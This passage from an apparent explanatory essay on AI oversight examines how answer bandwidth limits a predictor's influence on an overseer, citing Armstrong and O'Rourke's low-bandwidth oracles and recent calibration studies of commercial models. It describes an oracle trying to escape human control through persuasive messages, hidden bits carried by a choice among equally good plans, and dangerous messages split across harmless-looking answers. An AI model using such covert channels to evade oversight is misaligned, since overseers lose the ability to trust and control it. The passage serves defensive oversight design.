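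A malign hypothesis can also have more influence when there are more possible answers. Choosing one of k answers conveys at most log₂ k bits, so a yes or no conveys at most one bit and a choice among a million answers at most about 20. A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could convey up to about 16,600 bits.

A probability reported to one decimal place, such as 54.8%, is one of 1,001 possible answers between 0% and 100%, so it can carry about 10 bits of information. Rounding to the nearest 10% leaves 11 possible answers, or about 3.5 bits. If the overseer sees only whether the probability exceeds the threshold for evacuation, the report carries at most one bit.

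With two possible answers, agents in a malign hypothesis can influence the overseer only by changing which one the predictor favors, and the outcome may later be evidence against their hypothesis. They may not need to make an error when there are many possible answers. If 1,000 repair plans would all work equally well, the choice among them can convey about 10 bits without reducing accuracy, and no score based on whether the repair succeeds could reveal that the agents chose the plan for another reason. LawZero's argument that serious harm takes many coordinated errors is also more convincing for yes-or-no answers than for long texts.

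However, the number of bits does not measure how much damage an answer can do, since one wrong yes or no about the dam could be disastrous.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose limiting the possible answers for this reason. They assume a worst case in which an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, is trying to escape human control, and at least one possible message would persuade people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. At the extreme, the list contains just "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

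The proposal also requires the oracle to maximize only its reward for the current answer, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message across many harmless-looking answers. It further requires questions whose best answer doesn't change once people know it. This excludes self-fulfilling forecasts, such as naming a stock that rises because investors then buy it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can give answers of any length. It receives a reward only on the rare occasions when an automatic system scores its answer and nobody reads it, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. This removes a motive the predictor itself might have, but it wouldn't affect agents in a malign hypothesis, who don't choose their predictions to earn the predictor's reward. A short list of possible answers limits what those agents can do, whatever their motives.

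### Reducing the number of answers

An overseer with a million possible answers can group them, test only one set that matters to a decision, or split the question into smaller ones. The figures below are for ε = 0.1 and repeated draws from one distribution, with constants omitted.

| Approach | Observations needed | Bits the overseer receives | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 1,000,000 answers | 100,000 | 20 | Nothing |
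| Combine them into 100 groups | 1,000 | 6.6 | Differences within a group |
| Test one set of answers | About 100 | 1 | Everything that doesn't affect the decision |
| Ask 20 yes-or-no questions | About 100 for each question tested | 20 | Accuracy, as small errors multiply |

The usual method for free text is to group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question many times, have another model sort the responses by meaning, and treat the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They then compare this confidence with how often that group's answer is correct.

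The researchers tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The researchers' explanation is that training should remove calibration errors, because a base model that was right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident could reduce its training loss with a simple correction. This works only if the model can tell how likely each group of answers is before it starts to write. Step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning to follow instructions each broke the calibration. Most deployed assistants have had such training, and many also reason step by step.

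Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, applied a similar method to five commercial models. They collected 50 responses to each question and corrected for a bias that arises when the same responses both select the largest group and measure its share. A group that leads partly by luck will have too large a share, so they selected it with half of the responses and measured it with the other half. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the results were:

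| Model | Correct | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.515 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.203 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.377 | 0.172 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.606 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.602 | 0.512 |

The share of responses was the better measure in 12 of 15 combinations of model and question set, but it measures agreement rather than correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer about 83% of the time on these questions and was right 48% of the time. A predictor could give the same answer in every session because it relied on the same exotic hypothesis each time.

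Grouping answers limits influence only if the overseer never reads the original text. An overseer who sees only the label "repair the spillway" receives a few bits, rather than the thousands in the full plan. The model that sorts the answers must also be trustworthy, since it decides which label the overseer sees.

Testing a single set goes further, because the amount of data needed no longer depends on k. In an example from Fishelson and Mohri, holding a picnic brings its planner $100 in dry weather but costs $900 in rain, so the planner needs to know only whether the chance of rain is above 10%. An overseer deciding whether to evacuate a valley could likewise combine every kind of failure that would flood it and test that one probability. But a predictor could pass this test and still be wrong about which kind of failure to expect, so passing would be a poor reason to trust its repair plan.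 The overseer also has to know which decisions are coming, because each new decision may depend on a different set.

Splitting a question with many possible answers into a series of yes-or-no questions keeps all the detail. Twenty yes-or-no questions can single out one answer in a million if each one halves the remaining list. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* notes that conditional sampling, which means drawing outcomes from a chosen subset of the answers, has greatly reduced the data that tests need. An overseer can do this with a predictor by telling it to assume that the answer is in the subset. With real outcomes, the overseer can only select past cases that fall in the subset, and there may be very few.

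Small errors also compound, because the probability of the final answer is the product of 20 conditional probabilities. If each one is 5% too high, the product is about 2.7 times the correct value.

Splitting does not reduce the total number of bits either. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer, when people trust only messages of up to 5 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if people can check the first half before they ask for the second. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

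A repair plan for the dam might partly meet this requirement. Engineers could check a proposed diagnosis by drilling into the concrete before they asked which repair to make. But they would have to decide whether to let people move back into the valley before they could check a forecast that the repaired dam will stand for 50 years.
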